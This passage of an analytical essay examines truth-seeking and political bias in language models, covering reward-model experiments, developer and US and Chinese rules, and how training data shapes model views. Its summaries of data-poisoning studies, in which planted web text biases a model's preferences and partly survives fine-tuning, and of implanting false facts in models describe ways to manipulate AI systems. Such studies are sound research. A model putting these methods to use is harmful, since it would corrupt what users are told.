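Two conflicting claims about values can both be true, whereas at least one of two conflicting beliefs about geography must be false. For example, it can be true both that honesty requires telling a friend something painful and that kindness requires keeping quiet. Whoever tells the friend may be right to do so and also right to regret the hurt. A model that dropped one of these claims for the sake of consistency would be less accurate. Queloz concludes that a model can't fill gaps in its knowledge of values as it can in geography. It can remind people of considerations they have missed, but they have to judge for themselves which matters most.

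The argument is conditional, as Queloz says, and many philosophers reject the condition. Utilitarians measure every value by its contribution to a single quantity, such as the satisfaction of preferences. Kantians hold that real duties never conflict. If either group is right, moral truths could be as systematic as the truths of geography.

Even if pluralism is true, consistency can still help a model. "Honesty is a reason to speak" and "kindness is a reason to keep quiet" don't contradict each other, since neither settles what to do once everything has been considered. Without a way to rank them, a model can't deduce the verdict, and that is enough for Queloz's main point. But it can still detect that it has judged two similar cases differently, or that a general principle it already applies also covers a new case. If a model has learned that torturing prisoners is wrong in one country,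 it doesn't need separate training text for every other country.

Facts also vary in how closely they connect to other facts. The false law of gravity that Slocum and colleagues implanted contradicted much else their model had learned, while the false story about a golfer contradicted almost nothing. A model can't use consistency to work out either last week's election result or how to rank liberty and equality, but it can look up the election result.

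Researchers could test part of Queloz's claim by removing a random tenth of the statements on geography and on ethics from a model's training text, then measuring how many of each the model recovers. He predicts worse results for ethics. Scoring the answers would be difficult because the researchers would need moral statements that nearly everyone accepts, and those may be the ones that fit together best.

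### Reward models trained on facts

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether training a model on plain facts changes its politics, which should not happen if facts and values are cleanly separate. They used reward models, which score answers during fine-tuning. They trained three base models from the Pythia family, which were small even then, to give high scores to true statements and low scores to false ones. The four training datasets covered science questions, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and everyday facts written by other models. Each reward model then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, one from the left and one from the right on the same topic.

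The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The gap was usually wider for larger models, and it also varied by topic. The table shows the combined results by topic. Each figure is the sum of the general effect and the effect for that topic, and a negative number means that left-leaning statements scored higher.

| Topic | Right-leaning minus left-leaning score |
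|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 |
| Climate change | −0.07 |
| Healthcare | +0.02 |
| Taxation | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 |

The researchers investigated two explanations. Political material in the datasets could have taught the models to favour one side, but the researchers found it in only about 2 per cent of one dataset and under 1 per cent of the others, and removed it before training. False statements might also share a style with right-leaning ones, for instance by using "not" more often. To test this, the researchers trained a much simpler program that uses only runs of up to three words. It reproduced the pattern on the everyday facts but not on the other three datasets, so style probably doesn't explain most of the result.

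They left the cause open. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, attributes their finding to scientific consensus, which tends to agree with liberal positions on subjects such as climate and public health. This explanation doesn't fit the topics well, because the gap was widest on labour unions, where science doesn't settle which side is right, but modest on climate change and almost absent on healthcare.

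Pretraining is another possible cause of the gaps in the table. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that left-leaning documents were between 1.66 and 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones in the training datasets it examined, including those of a Pythia model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) argues more generally that reward models take on values from the base models they are built from. Neither paper shows that pretraining caused these gaps.

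The political statements, which GPT-3.5 wrote, may also be to blame because some pairs are not true opposites. One left-leaning statement says that LGBTQ+ people should have the same rights as any other citizen, while its partner says that LGBTQ+ rights "undermine traditional values". A model could prefer the first because it sounds milder. When a small Google model classified the statements, it gave an average probability of 0.81 that the left-leaning ones were liberal, but only 0.65 that the right-leaning ones were conservative.

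Researchers could narrow these possibilities by training the same reward models with the labels reversed, so that false statements get the high scores. If learning to prefer truth causes the lean, the models should now lean right. If left-leaning statements still score higher, the cause lies in the base models or the test statements. Until someone runs such a test, the experiment is evidence that training on facts can have political side effects, but it doesn't show that the truth leans left.

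### When an accurate model looks partisan

Better evidence supports a more modest claim, that false statements are not always equally common on both sides. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) studied Community Notes, which lets X users attach corrections to posts. They counted a post as misleading only when users with diverse views agreed that it was, which answers the common objection that fact-checkers are liberals. By this measure, the system flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, though Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented among users.

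A fact-checker that treats everyone alike will flag one side more often if that side posts more falsehoods. Suppose two parties each publish 1,000 posts, of which 200 are false for party A and 100 for party B. A chatbot catches 90 per cent of false posts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of true ones, whoever wrote them. It flags 220 posts from party A (180 false and 40 true) and 135 from party B (90 false and 45 true). To make the totals equal, its developer would have to let more of party A's falsehoods through or flag more of party B's true statements. The Oxford Internet Institute's *social media users actions rather than biased policies could drive differences* describes research in *Nature* on how neutral rules can likewise lead to more account suspensions on one side.

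According to this argument, a developer that insists on political balance in factual answers makes its model less truthful and benefits the side that makes more false claims. Hagendorff goes further and argues that any model trained to be honest and harmless will inevitably lean left.

### When accuracy becomes an excuse

The same totals can come from a biased model. Suppose instead that each party publishes 100 false posts and 900 true ones. The chatbot catches 90 of the false posts from each party, but wrongly flags 130 of party A's true posts and 45 of party B's, so it again flags 220 posts from party A and 135 from party B. A developer could cite the research on misinformation and say that its model is accurate, although the whole difference comes from unfair treatment of party A. An average difference between groups never justifies calling a particular claim false without checking it.

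Something like this may have happened with ChatGPT. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) reports that the model disproportionately rejected statements about the AfD, a right-wing German party, even when it lacked the relevant knowledge. Accuracy can't explain the rejections it made without that knowledge. The study leaves open whether the model was biased against the AfD or was imitating people's readiness to challenge controversial claims.

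A model can also mislead by choosing which true statements to include. An answer about a politician that lists only her failures may be correct in every detail. Asking the model the same questions about politicians from both parties would reveal this, but checking each sentence for accuracy would not.

Hagendorff's own argument relies on more than accuracy. He notes that developers train models to avoid harm and to be fair, but not to honour loyalty, authority or tradition, which conservatives tend to value more. This may well push models to the left, and he defends the result on ethical grounds. But the developer is choosing which values to train, and facts about vaccines or the climate cannot justify that choice. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, asked chatbots for policy recommendations and found mostly left-leaning viewpoints in every chatbot's answers.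 Policy recommendations depend on values as well as facts, so accuracy could explain only part of this pattern.

For factual claims, testers can tell an accurate model from a biased one by calculating its error rate separately for each side. In the example, the fair chatbot wrongly flags 5 per cent of each party's true posts, while the biased one wrongly flags about 14 per cent of party A's and 5 per cent of party B's. The comparison needs an answer key that people on both sides accept, which Community Notes tries to provide. Value judgments have no such key, so a developer can't defend a model's lean on them as accuracy.

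## How companies and governments define truth-seeking

Several large developers publish rules on how their models should handle facts and political values. Governments also write such rules, either as customers or as regulators. The rules share words such as "truth", "objectivity" and "neutrality", but they differ in what they require and in who judges whether a model complies.

### What developers have published

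xAI uses the term "truth-seeking" most prominently. PolitiFact reports Elon Musk's promise that Grok 4, released in July 2025, would be "maximally truth-seeking". The phrase provides no test of whether the model succeeded, but the system prompts that xAI publishes are more specific. In spring 2025 they told Grok not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. In July, as Fortune (2025) reported, xAI told it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated.

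The condition about substantiation fits truth-seeking because it requires evidence. The instruction about the media makes the model judge a source before reading it. A careful reader would judge a newspaper column, which may well be biased, by its arguments and the paper's record. A version from mid-July extended the assumption of bias to users of X, which is at least more even-handed. It also let Grok ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer, or for a set format, when the question was political and subjective. Musk later praised Grok for answering "No" to the question about stolen land, although this instruction allowed Grok to avoid one-word answers to such questions.

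Only xAI judges whether Grok follows these instructions, and outsiders rely on the published prompts, which may be incomplete. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 partly on a sentence in its prompt that was missing from the published history.

OpenAI publishes its rules for models in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Under the heading "Seek the truth together", OpenAI directs the model to help users reach their own conclusions without steering them towards an agenda of its own. By default, the model should rely on evidence for factual questions, describe the significant views fairly on contested ones, and express any uncertainty it has.

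OpenAI says that most of its guidelines are defaults, which users and companies building products on its models can override. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "Assume an objective point of view" and "Do not lie" as user-level rules in a 2025 edition, which means a user can set them aside. This is sensible when somebody wants a one-sided speech for a debating contest or a game that involves bluffing. A company can also give its chatbot a political outlook, but according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, it may not present the chatbot as neutral while secretly promoting an agenda.

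Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to describing inquiry. It says Claude should follow the evidence where it leads and examine convenient conclusions at least as critically as inconvenient ones. On politics, it says Claude should act somewhat like a judge or a civil servant, who serves people of all parties. Claude should use neutral terms, give balanced information and generally keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. This applies where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so, even if some users dislike the answer.

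That division is workable, but Anthropic decides which questions fall on each side. Under the constitution, Claude should also give Anthropic's interests no special weight when advising people. This partly addresses the requirement that a model's errors should not follow its developer's, but a company's staff can still pass on a sincere mistake, about immigration for example, even when the company gains nothing from it. Anthropic uses the constitution in training and acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. The company has also released its test of political even-handedness for other developers to run, so outsiders can check one part of the standard.

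Google's guidelines for its Gemini app concentrate on how to treat users. Gemini should present several viewpoints on divisive political subjects, even when asked for its own opinion. If a user asks for the case for one side, Gemini should make it without lecturing. The guidelines also prohibit factual errors, but only those that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances.

### The United States government as a customer

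On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It lets federal agencies buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) sets out how agencies must apply them. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal spending.

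The first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis. They must "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This covers truthfulness and part of calibration, but despite its name, the principle doesn't require a model to look for evidence or revise its answers.

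The second principle, ideological neutrality, sets two rules. Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's answers, unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily find out about them. Because the second rule covers only intentional encoding, a developer does not break it if a model's leaning is an unintended effect of its training data, although the model may still fall short of the first rule. The exception for accessible judgments makes the second rule resemble OpenAI's, since both mainly target concealment.

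Vought's memorandum tells agencies what to ask of a vendor. At a minimum, they must request

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises things such as training, known risks and test scores;
- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

A vendor could supply all four without testing its model's politics. An agency that wants more assurance can ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests, such as one that uses pairs of prompts on political topics. But the memorandum sets no pass mark, so the agency has to decide for itself whether, for example, treating both sides equally in 94 per cent of the pairs is good enough. The agency must also include the requirements in the contract and reserve the right to end it if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

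Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where feasible.

### Three versions of one policy

The agencies have since written contract terms that differ from the memorandum and from one another. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a clause for its contractors. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, published drafts in March and June 2026 and a final clause in September, which took effect on 19 October.

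| Text | Truth | Politics | If a vendor falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget office memorandum | Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty | No manipulation in favour of dogmas, and no intentional, undisclosed judgments | The agency can end the contract if the vendor won't correct the problem |
| Energy Department clause | The contractor must use reasonable processes to promote accuracy, and document the model's limitations | Default answers must not favour or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint | After a period to fix the problem, the department can withhold payment or suspend functions |
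| GSA clause | The contractor must make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity | No general duty of neutrality, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" | The government can suspend use of the model at any time |

The Energy Department is stricter on neutrality than the budget office. Its clause covers any systematic leaning, whether or not the developer intended it. Contractors must test for such leanings, using pairs of prompts where feasible, and re-check compliance every year. But the clause mostly requires a careful process for truth, and contractors must make corrections when the government reports repeated inaccuracies.

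The clause's requirements of accuracy and neutrality can conflict. An accurate answer about the cause of global warming disadvantages one viewpoint, so the neutrality rule forbids it if read literally. An official would probably not enforce the rule that way, but the clause does not state which requirement comes first.

GSA moved in the other direction. Its June draft required models to be truthful and nonpartisan, and banned developers from introducing partisan bias through training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents or system prompts. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describes how the final clause replaced these requirements with the duty to make reasonable efforts. Because the draft named nearly every way a developer's choices can affect an answer, it contained the most direct ban on developer influence in any of the American texts. The ban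 would have been difficult to enforce, since every choice of training data affects a model somehow and an agency rarely has the access needed to show that a particular choice caused a partisan answer.

The final clause, as quoted in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, still allows the government to run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". A contractor must also report within seven days any material change that increases bias or makes answers less truthful.

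The Pentagon's guidance stayed closer to the budget office's wording. It was first reported on 23 October, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*, compliance with the order and memorandum is mandatory, and a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an answer that appears to violate the principles. Officials may adapt the model contract terms to the complexity and risk of each purchase. A company that sells one chatbot to all these agencies may therefore have to meet several definitions of neutrality.

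None of the three texts in the table requires testing whether a model changes its answers when good evidence changes, or whether its errors match its developer's. An agency could add such tests, because the memorandum lets it ask about anything directly relevant to the principles, and GSA's reference to "other factors" is even broader.

### Whether a government can define neutrality

Critics object that a government that decides what counts as ideological will impose its own ideology. The order's wording gives them grounds. It rules out models that incorporate "ideological biases or social agendas", and Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a law firm analysis, notes that the order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) among them. The order names no right-wing equivalent. People disagree about DEI partly because their values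 differ, so treating it as a bias to remove takes a side in that disagreement.

Some later texts dropped DEI as an example. Vought's statement of the principles refers only to "ideological dogmas". GSA's March draft still named DEI, but its June draft did not, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes. Unlike the March draft, the June draft also required the government to explain the basis for a finding against a contractor. Removing the example makes the wording more neutral but vaguer, though officials can still consult the order to see what "ideological" means.

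Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were also among the firms with major objections to the June draft, including to its unbiased AI principles (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). In FedScoop's *'Hallelujah'*, Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, welcomes the removal of the principles from most of the final clause and calls the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants the government to test models for bias. She worries that "unsolicited ideological content" could mean whatever officials dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final clause leaves less room for political abuse than the drafts did, though an official could still use it to pressure a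 vendor.

The usual reply is that the government is only choosing what to buy, and companies remain free to sell different models to other customers. The order itself expresses reluctance to regulate models on the private market but claims a duty to be selective about federal purchases. The US Supreme Court has drawn a similar line. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), it allowed the government to fund family-planning clinics on condition that they did not promote abortion within the funded programme. In 2013 it struck down a rule that required organisations receiving money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because that condition reached beyond the programme. Neither case concerned AI, but they suggest that the government has more freedom to specify the model it receives than to demand changes to the one a company sells to everyone else.

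The reply is strongest if a vendor can meet the terms with a separate configuration for federal users. Vought's memorandum allows for this, since it lists customisable instructions among the controls an agency may ask about. But fine-tuning a separate model is expensive, and a developer may find it simpler to change the model everybody uses, in which case the government's terms also affect the public.

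The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* concludes that Anthropic was adapting Claude to current political demands, and points to a training goal about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions". The timing is consistent with that conclusion. Anthropic published its work on even-handedness in November 2025, as the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI", according to Fortune (2025). But the quotation is weak evidence, because the full sentence also mentions progressive viewpoints, and Anthropic describes its aim as being fair to people across the political spectrum. A company could adopt that aim because it wants federal contracts or conservative customers, or because it thinks fairness requires it.

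As a buyer, the government may be entitled to set the terms, but that doesn't mean the terms describe neutrality correctly. Members of the public who use an agency's website chatbot to ask about benefits or vaccines also did not choose the definition. One way to check a definition is to imagine the other party in office. A later administration could keep the same procedure and name "climate denial" as the dogma to exclude. Anyone who would object to that should want the text to state a standard that doesn't depend on who applies it, such as equal error rates on claims from each side.

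### China's content rules

GSA's clause also requires contractors to disclose whether anyone has modified a model to meet a foreign government's requirements, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. China has detailed requirements of this kind for services offered to the public in China.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* with six other government bodies in 2023. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites people to subvert the state or undermines national unity. Developers must also work to make their training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. An earlier draft would have required output to be true and accurate, but the final version calls for effective steps to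 improve accuracy. GSA made a similar change.

The measures use some of the vocabulary of truth-seeking, but they don't exempt true statements from their political rules. For example, Chinese troops killed large numbers of civilians in Beijing in June 1989, and a model that explained this fully would be accurate but would probably break the rules on political content.

China's rules are also easier to test than the American principles. Under a 2024 technical document, which later became the basis of a national standard, providers must prepare at least 2,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of them. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a third set, which includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes, so a chatbot can't comply just by avoiding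 politics, as Alice did when asked about Bucha. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the regulator, so the state ultimately decides which answers are acceptable.

### A legal duty to tell the truth

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute propose a different kind of regulation in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024). They are concerned about "careless speech", meaning confident and plausible answers that contain errors, misleading references or biased information. Each error may be too small to justify a lawsuit, but they argue that the errors accumulate and damage science, education and the stock of facts that a democracy shares.

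"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) examines European Union law and finds only limited duties to tell the truth, mostly confined to particular sectors. It proposes a general duty for companies that provide language models, drawing on the obligations of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries, and on a German case that held Google liable for defamatory search suggestions. Because the duty would fall on the provider, nobody would need to decide whether the model has beliefs or intentions.

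The main objection is that somebody has to decide what is true. A regulator with the power to punish false answers about an election could also punish true ones by declaring them false, and a cautious company might make its model repeat the official account or avoid the subject. Evans and colleagues had the same worry about whoever enforces their standard against negligent falsehoods. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell want open and democratic processes to determine how developers should align their models with the truth, so that no company or ministry decides alone. That would make it harder for one group to take control, but a majority can be wrong about a fact, so public participation is better suited to setting priorities than to establishing facts such as what happened at Bucha.

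The duty is easiest to defend when it requires providers to take reasonable care over accuracy, rather than to be correct every time. A law could make them measure and publish their error rates on settled questions and fix known faults, such as invented court judgments, without letting officials decide which opinions are acceptable. It would do little about how chatbots handle contested questions, such as the death penalty or who provoked a war. But it could give a court grounds to act against a developer that deliberately trained a model on a false account of a recent event, if someone could prove where the falsehood came from.

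## How the choice of training data carries views into a model

A developer that wanted its model to repeat a falsehood could train it on thousands of documents asserting that falsehood, as in the baking temperature experiment. It could also change the model's answers using only true sentences, because pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards the proportions in its training text, and the developer has a lot of influence over those proportions.

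Suppose a city introduces rent control and 1,000 accurate articles describe the results. Half are about tenants who kept their homes, and half are about landlords who stopped building. A model trained on all of them will tend to mention both effects. If the developer happens to keep 400 of the tenant articles and 100 of the landlord articles, the model will emphasize the benefit to tenants, even though every article it was trained on is accurate.

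### How true sentences can shift an answer

Developers first decide which sites to collect. Many take most of their text from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, but some publishers block crawlers or charge for access. If a newspaper that opposes rent control has a paywall and one that supports it doesn't, the crawler gets only the second newspaper's articles. Paying for a licence can correct this imbalance or make it worse, depending on which newspaper the developer pays.

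Quality filters then score each page and discard those below a threshold. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), developers typically train these filters to recognise text that resembles Wikipedia or seems educational. Such a filter might keep an economist's report on housing supply and discard a tenant's forum post about her rent, even if the post is just as accurate.

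The mix of languages in the training data matters because a model answering in Chinese, for example, draws more heavily on Chinese text. In some languages, a government writes much of what is online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) finds that state media make up as much as 17.8 per cent of the web data in Uyghur, a language spoken mainly in western China. A developer that doubled the weight of its Uyghur text to serve Uyghur speakers better would also double the weight of Uyghur state media.

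Text that is repeated in the training data has more influence on the model. If 90 sites print a news agency's report and one site prints a local reporter's, the model trains on the agency's account 90 times and the reporter's once. Developers remove exact copies, but reworded ones are harder to catch. They also deliberately repeat text they trust. OpenAI trained its 2020 model, GPT-3, on Wikipedia more than three times over, but on less than half of its much larger web crawl.

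Developers can also have a language model rewrite web pages or produce new text, and that model picks the words. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) gives an example from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's model writes. Wikipedia says Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a "Heartbeat Bill" that restricts abortion. Grokipedia reports the same event but opens the sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The addition may well be true, but "pro-life" is the term that opponents of abortion use for themselves. A model trained on many such sentences would learn to describe politicians in the language of their supporters.

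### Training on partisan text

The best-known controlled experiment on how training data carries views into a model is now mainly of historical interest. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text. News outlets and the discussion site Reddit each supplied one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning collection. The collections were about the same size, and the researchers had removed posts that a classifier marked as hateful.

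The researchers measured the results with the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives a social and an economic score, each from −10 to 10. RoBERTa fills in missing words instead of writing answers, so they gave it each statement followed by "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "disagree".

Training on partisan text generally moved the models in the direction of the text's leaning, left or right. In the most striking case, left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most shifts were much smaller. RoBERTa's social score changed by an average of 1.60 points after training on Reddit and 0.64 after training on news. The researchers tried to produce an extreme model by using more partisan text and repeating it more often, but this didn't push the scores to the ends of the scale.

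The Political Compass has well-known faults, including vague statements and an unclear scoring method. In a second part of the experiment, which is more relevant to truth-seeking, Feng and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa to detect false claims, using the same fact-checked examples for each. The versions previously trained on left-leaning text caught more misinformation from right-leaning media and missed more from left-leaning media, and the reverse was true of those trained on right-leaning text. The partisan text had therefore affected factual judgments as well as opinions. Overall accuracy changed little, from 88.8 per cent for the original model to 86.0 per cent for the least accurate version, so a single accuracy score would have hidden most of the difference.

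In a similar but more recent experiment, Graf and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on ordinary web text plus a little that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When the added text made up a thousandth of the training data, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5 per cent of test comparisons, against 52.5 per cent for a model trained without it. Fine-tuning both models on ordinary conversations that didn't mention the companies reduced the gap to 2.7 points, with 54.0 per cent for the first model and 51.3 for the second. The smallest models kept about 40 per cent of the effect after fine-tuning.

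This is good evidence that later training can suppress much of what a model learned in pretraining. But these models are tiny by commercial standards, and a preference between aircraft makers may be easier to remove than a political outlook expressed across millions of documents.

### The politics of open training data

Neither experiment shows how partisan ordinary training text is. Commercial developers rarely let outsiders see their training data, so *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* examined the datasets used to train three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. The researchers drew random samples of between 175,000 and 474,000 English documents from each pretraining dataset and had two language models classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Documents without a clear lean, including nonpolitical ones, counted as neutral.

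| Pretraining data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left for each right |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main stage | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| OLMo 3, later and more filtered stage | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |

About 95 per cent of the documents were neutral. The balance was nearly the same in OLMo 3's later, more strictly filtered stage, but the two stages also draw on different sources, so comparing them doesn't isolate the filter's effect. In validation tests, the classifiers missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, so the real imbalance may be larger. A separate count, based on the known leanings of news outlets, showed an imbalance in the same direction in the three datasets where it was possible.

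Training data can lean left without the developer having favoured the left, because people may publish more left-leaning text in English, or more of it may be free to crawl. The right ratio is also unclear. Equal numbers of documents on each side would give a fringe view the same weight as a popular one.

The researchers then compared each dataset with the model trained on it. They took 239 policy statements from voting guides in seven European countries, asked the model about each one 2,160 times in varied wording, and grouped the answers into eight issues, such as migration and the welfare state. They also measured how often the training documents supported or opposed each position. The average correlation between the models' answers and the positions in their training documents was 0.88. For OLMo 3 it was already 0.91 or higher before fine-tuning, which suggests that much of the pattern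 was in place by the end of pretraining.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Each figure rests on only eight issues, and the correlation for Pythia, which often gave invalid answers, was 0.66 and not statistically significant. The positions in the pretraining datasets are also similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so Falcon 2's answers would probably match Pythia's training data almost as well as its own. The researchers say that the association doesn't establish cause.

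### State media across languages

Governments can influence a model before developers select its training data, by controlling what people publish. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of this influence, five of them about China. The researchers began with about 530,000 newspaper articles that they could trace to scripts from the central government, and 199,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

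A search for long passages from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, found about 3.1 million matching documents. That is 1.64 per cent of the total, and roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer that blocked those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

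Commercial developers don't publish their Chinese training data, so the researchers looked for traces of it in the models. They gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of phrases typical of state media, and the models completed between 3 and 10 per cent of the phrases word for word. This rate was at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web, which suggests that the state media phrases appeared in the models' training data.

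To test the text's effect, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had been trained on little Chinese text, and then fine-tuned it in English. They used the scripted articles to pretrain one version, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates for another, and ordinary Chinese web pages for a third. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable than the original's almost 80 per cent of the time. Training on the other two collections also made its answers more favourable, but less strongly. For example, the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The original model's answer was yes, while the answer from the version trained on scripted news was that China is a democratic country.

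If commercial models learn from the same material, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each came from. They judged the Chinese one more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time on questions about China, and about half the time on other questions. Questions from real users gave similar results. The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their language. The less free a country's press, the more favourable the answers in its language tended to be, compared with those in English. The researchers report on Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public, that GPT-5.5 shows the same pattern in 38 countries.

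The Llama experiment shows cause and effect, but in a small model. The evidence from commercial models comes from systems closer to those people use, but it could have other explanations, such as a developer fine-tuning its model differently in each language. Waight and colleagues say that no single study is conclusive and that influence through training data is the explanation that best fits all six studies. This seems right, especially since the scripted articles had a stronger effect than other state-controlled news about the same events.

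The results show how favourable the answers were, not how accurate. A favourable answer can be true, and a free press can be too negative. In the freest countries, some models were harsher in the local language than in English. But a government's record is the same in every language, so a consistent gap between languages means that something else is affecting the answers.

Censorship adds to the effect by removing criticism that people would otherwise have published, and changes in access to the web may add to it too. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* reports that outlets under government editorial control supplied 39 per cent of the state media pages in English-language crawls in 2013 and 93 per cent in 2025. The share may have risen because independent public broadcasters began to block crawlers, or because governments published more.

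### Selection by developers and publication by outsiders

Waight and colleagues think the influence they found has so far been indirect and unintentional. Chinese officials presumably wrote their scripts for newspaper readers, and developers later collected the resulting articles with other text. Outsiders can also publish text in the hope that a crawler will collect it. Graf and colleagues simulated this with comments on public websites and found that most would never reach a training dataset, but some would. When another model rewrote the pages, about two-thirds of the planted opinions remained. They tested one open filtering process and posted nothing on real sites, so the results may not hold for commercial developers.

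Some developers openly filter out such material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model from the Latvian company Tilde, which removed Russian state propaganda from its training data. The paper argues that Russian law punishes people who depart from the state's position on subjects such as gay rights, so Russian web pages overstate how many people agree with it. Latvia has its own reasons to dislike Russian propaganda, but the same argument would apply to any government that punished dissent this way, including one that Latvians admired. To be even-handed, a developer would have to apply the same rule to every language whose speakers can't publish freely, whereas *TildeOpen LLM* argues for special treatment of Russian.

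A developer that leaves state media in its training data has also made a choice, even if it never considered removing it. Keeping or removing that material affects whose views the model learns.

### Rewriting the corpus

In June 2025, Elon Musk proposed an ambitious form of deliberate data selection. The Decoder reported that he wanted Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and xAI to then retrain the model on the result. He said that models trained on uncorrected data contained "far too much garbage". It is unclear whether xAI has done the retraining.

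Using Grok to correct the training data could help, because a base model learns popular mistakes along with everything else. Suppose 80 of 100 pages have a fact right and 20 have it wrong. A model trained on them will tend to give the right version about 80 per cent of the time. If Grok first corrects the 20 pages, the new model will almost always be right. But if Grok is mistaken about this fact, it will change the 80 correct pages instead, and the new model will almost always be wrong. It will also be confident, because none of the pages will still have the right version. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", so he may have wanted to remove more than plain errors.

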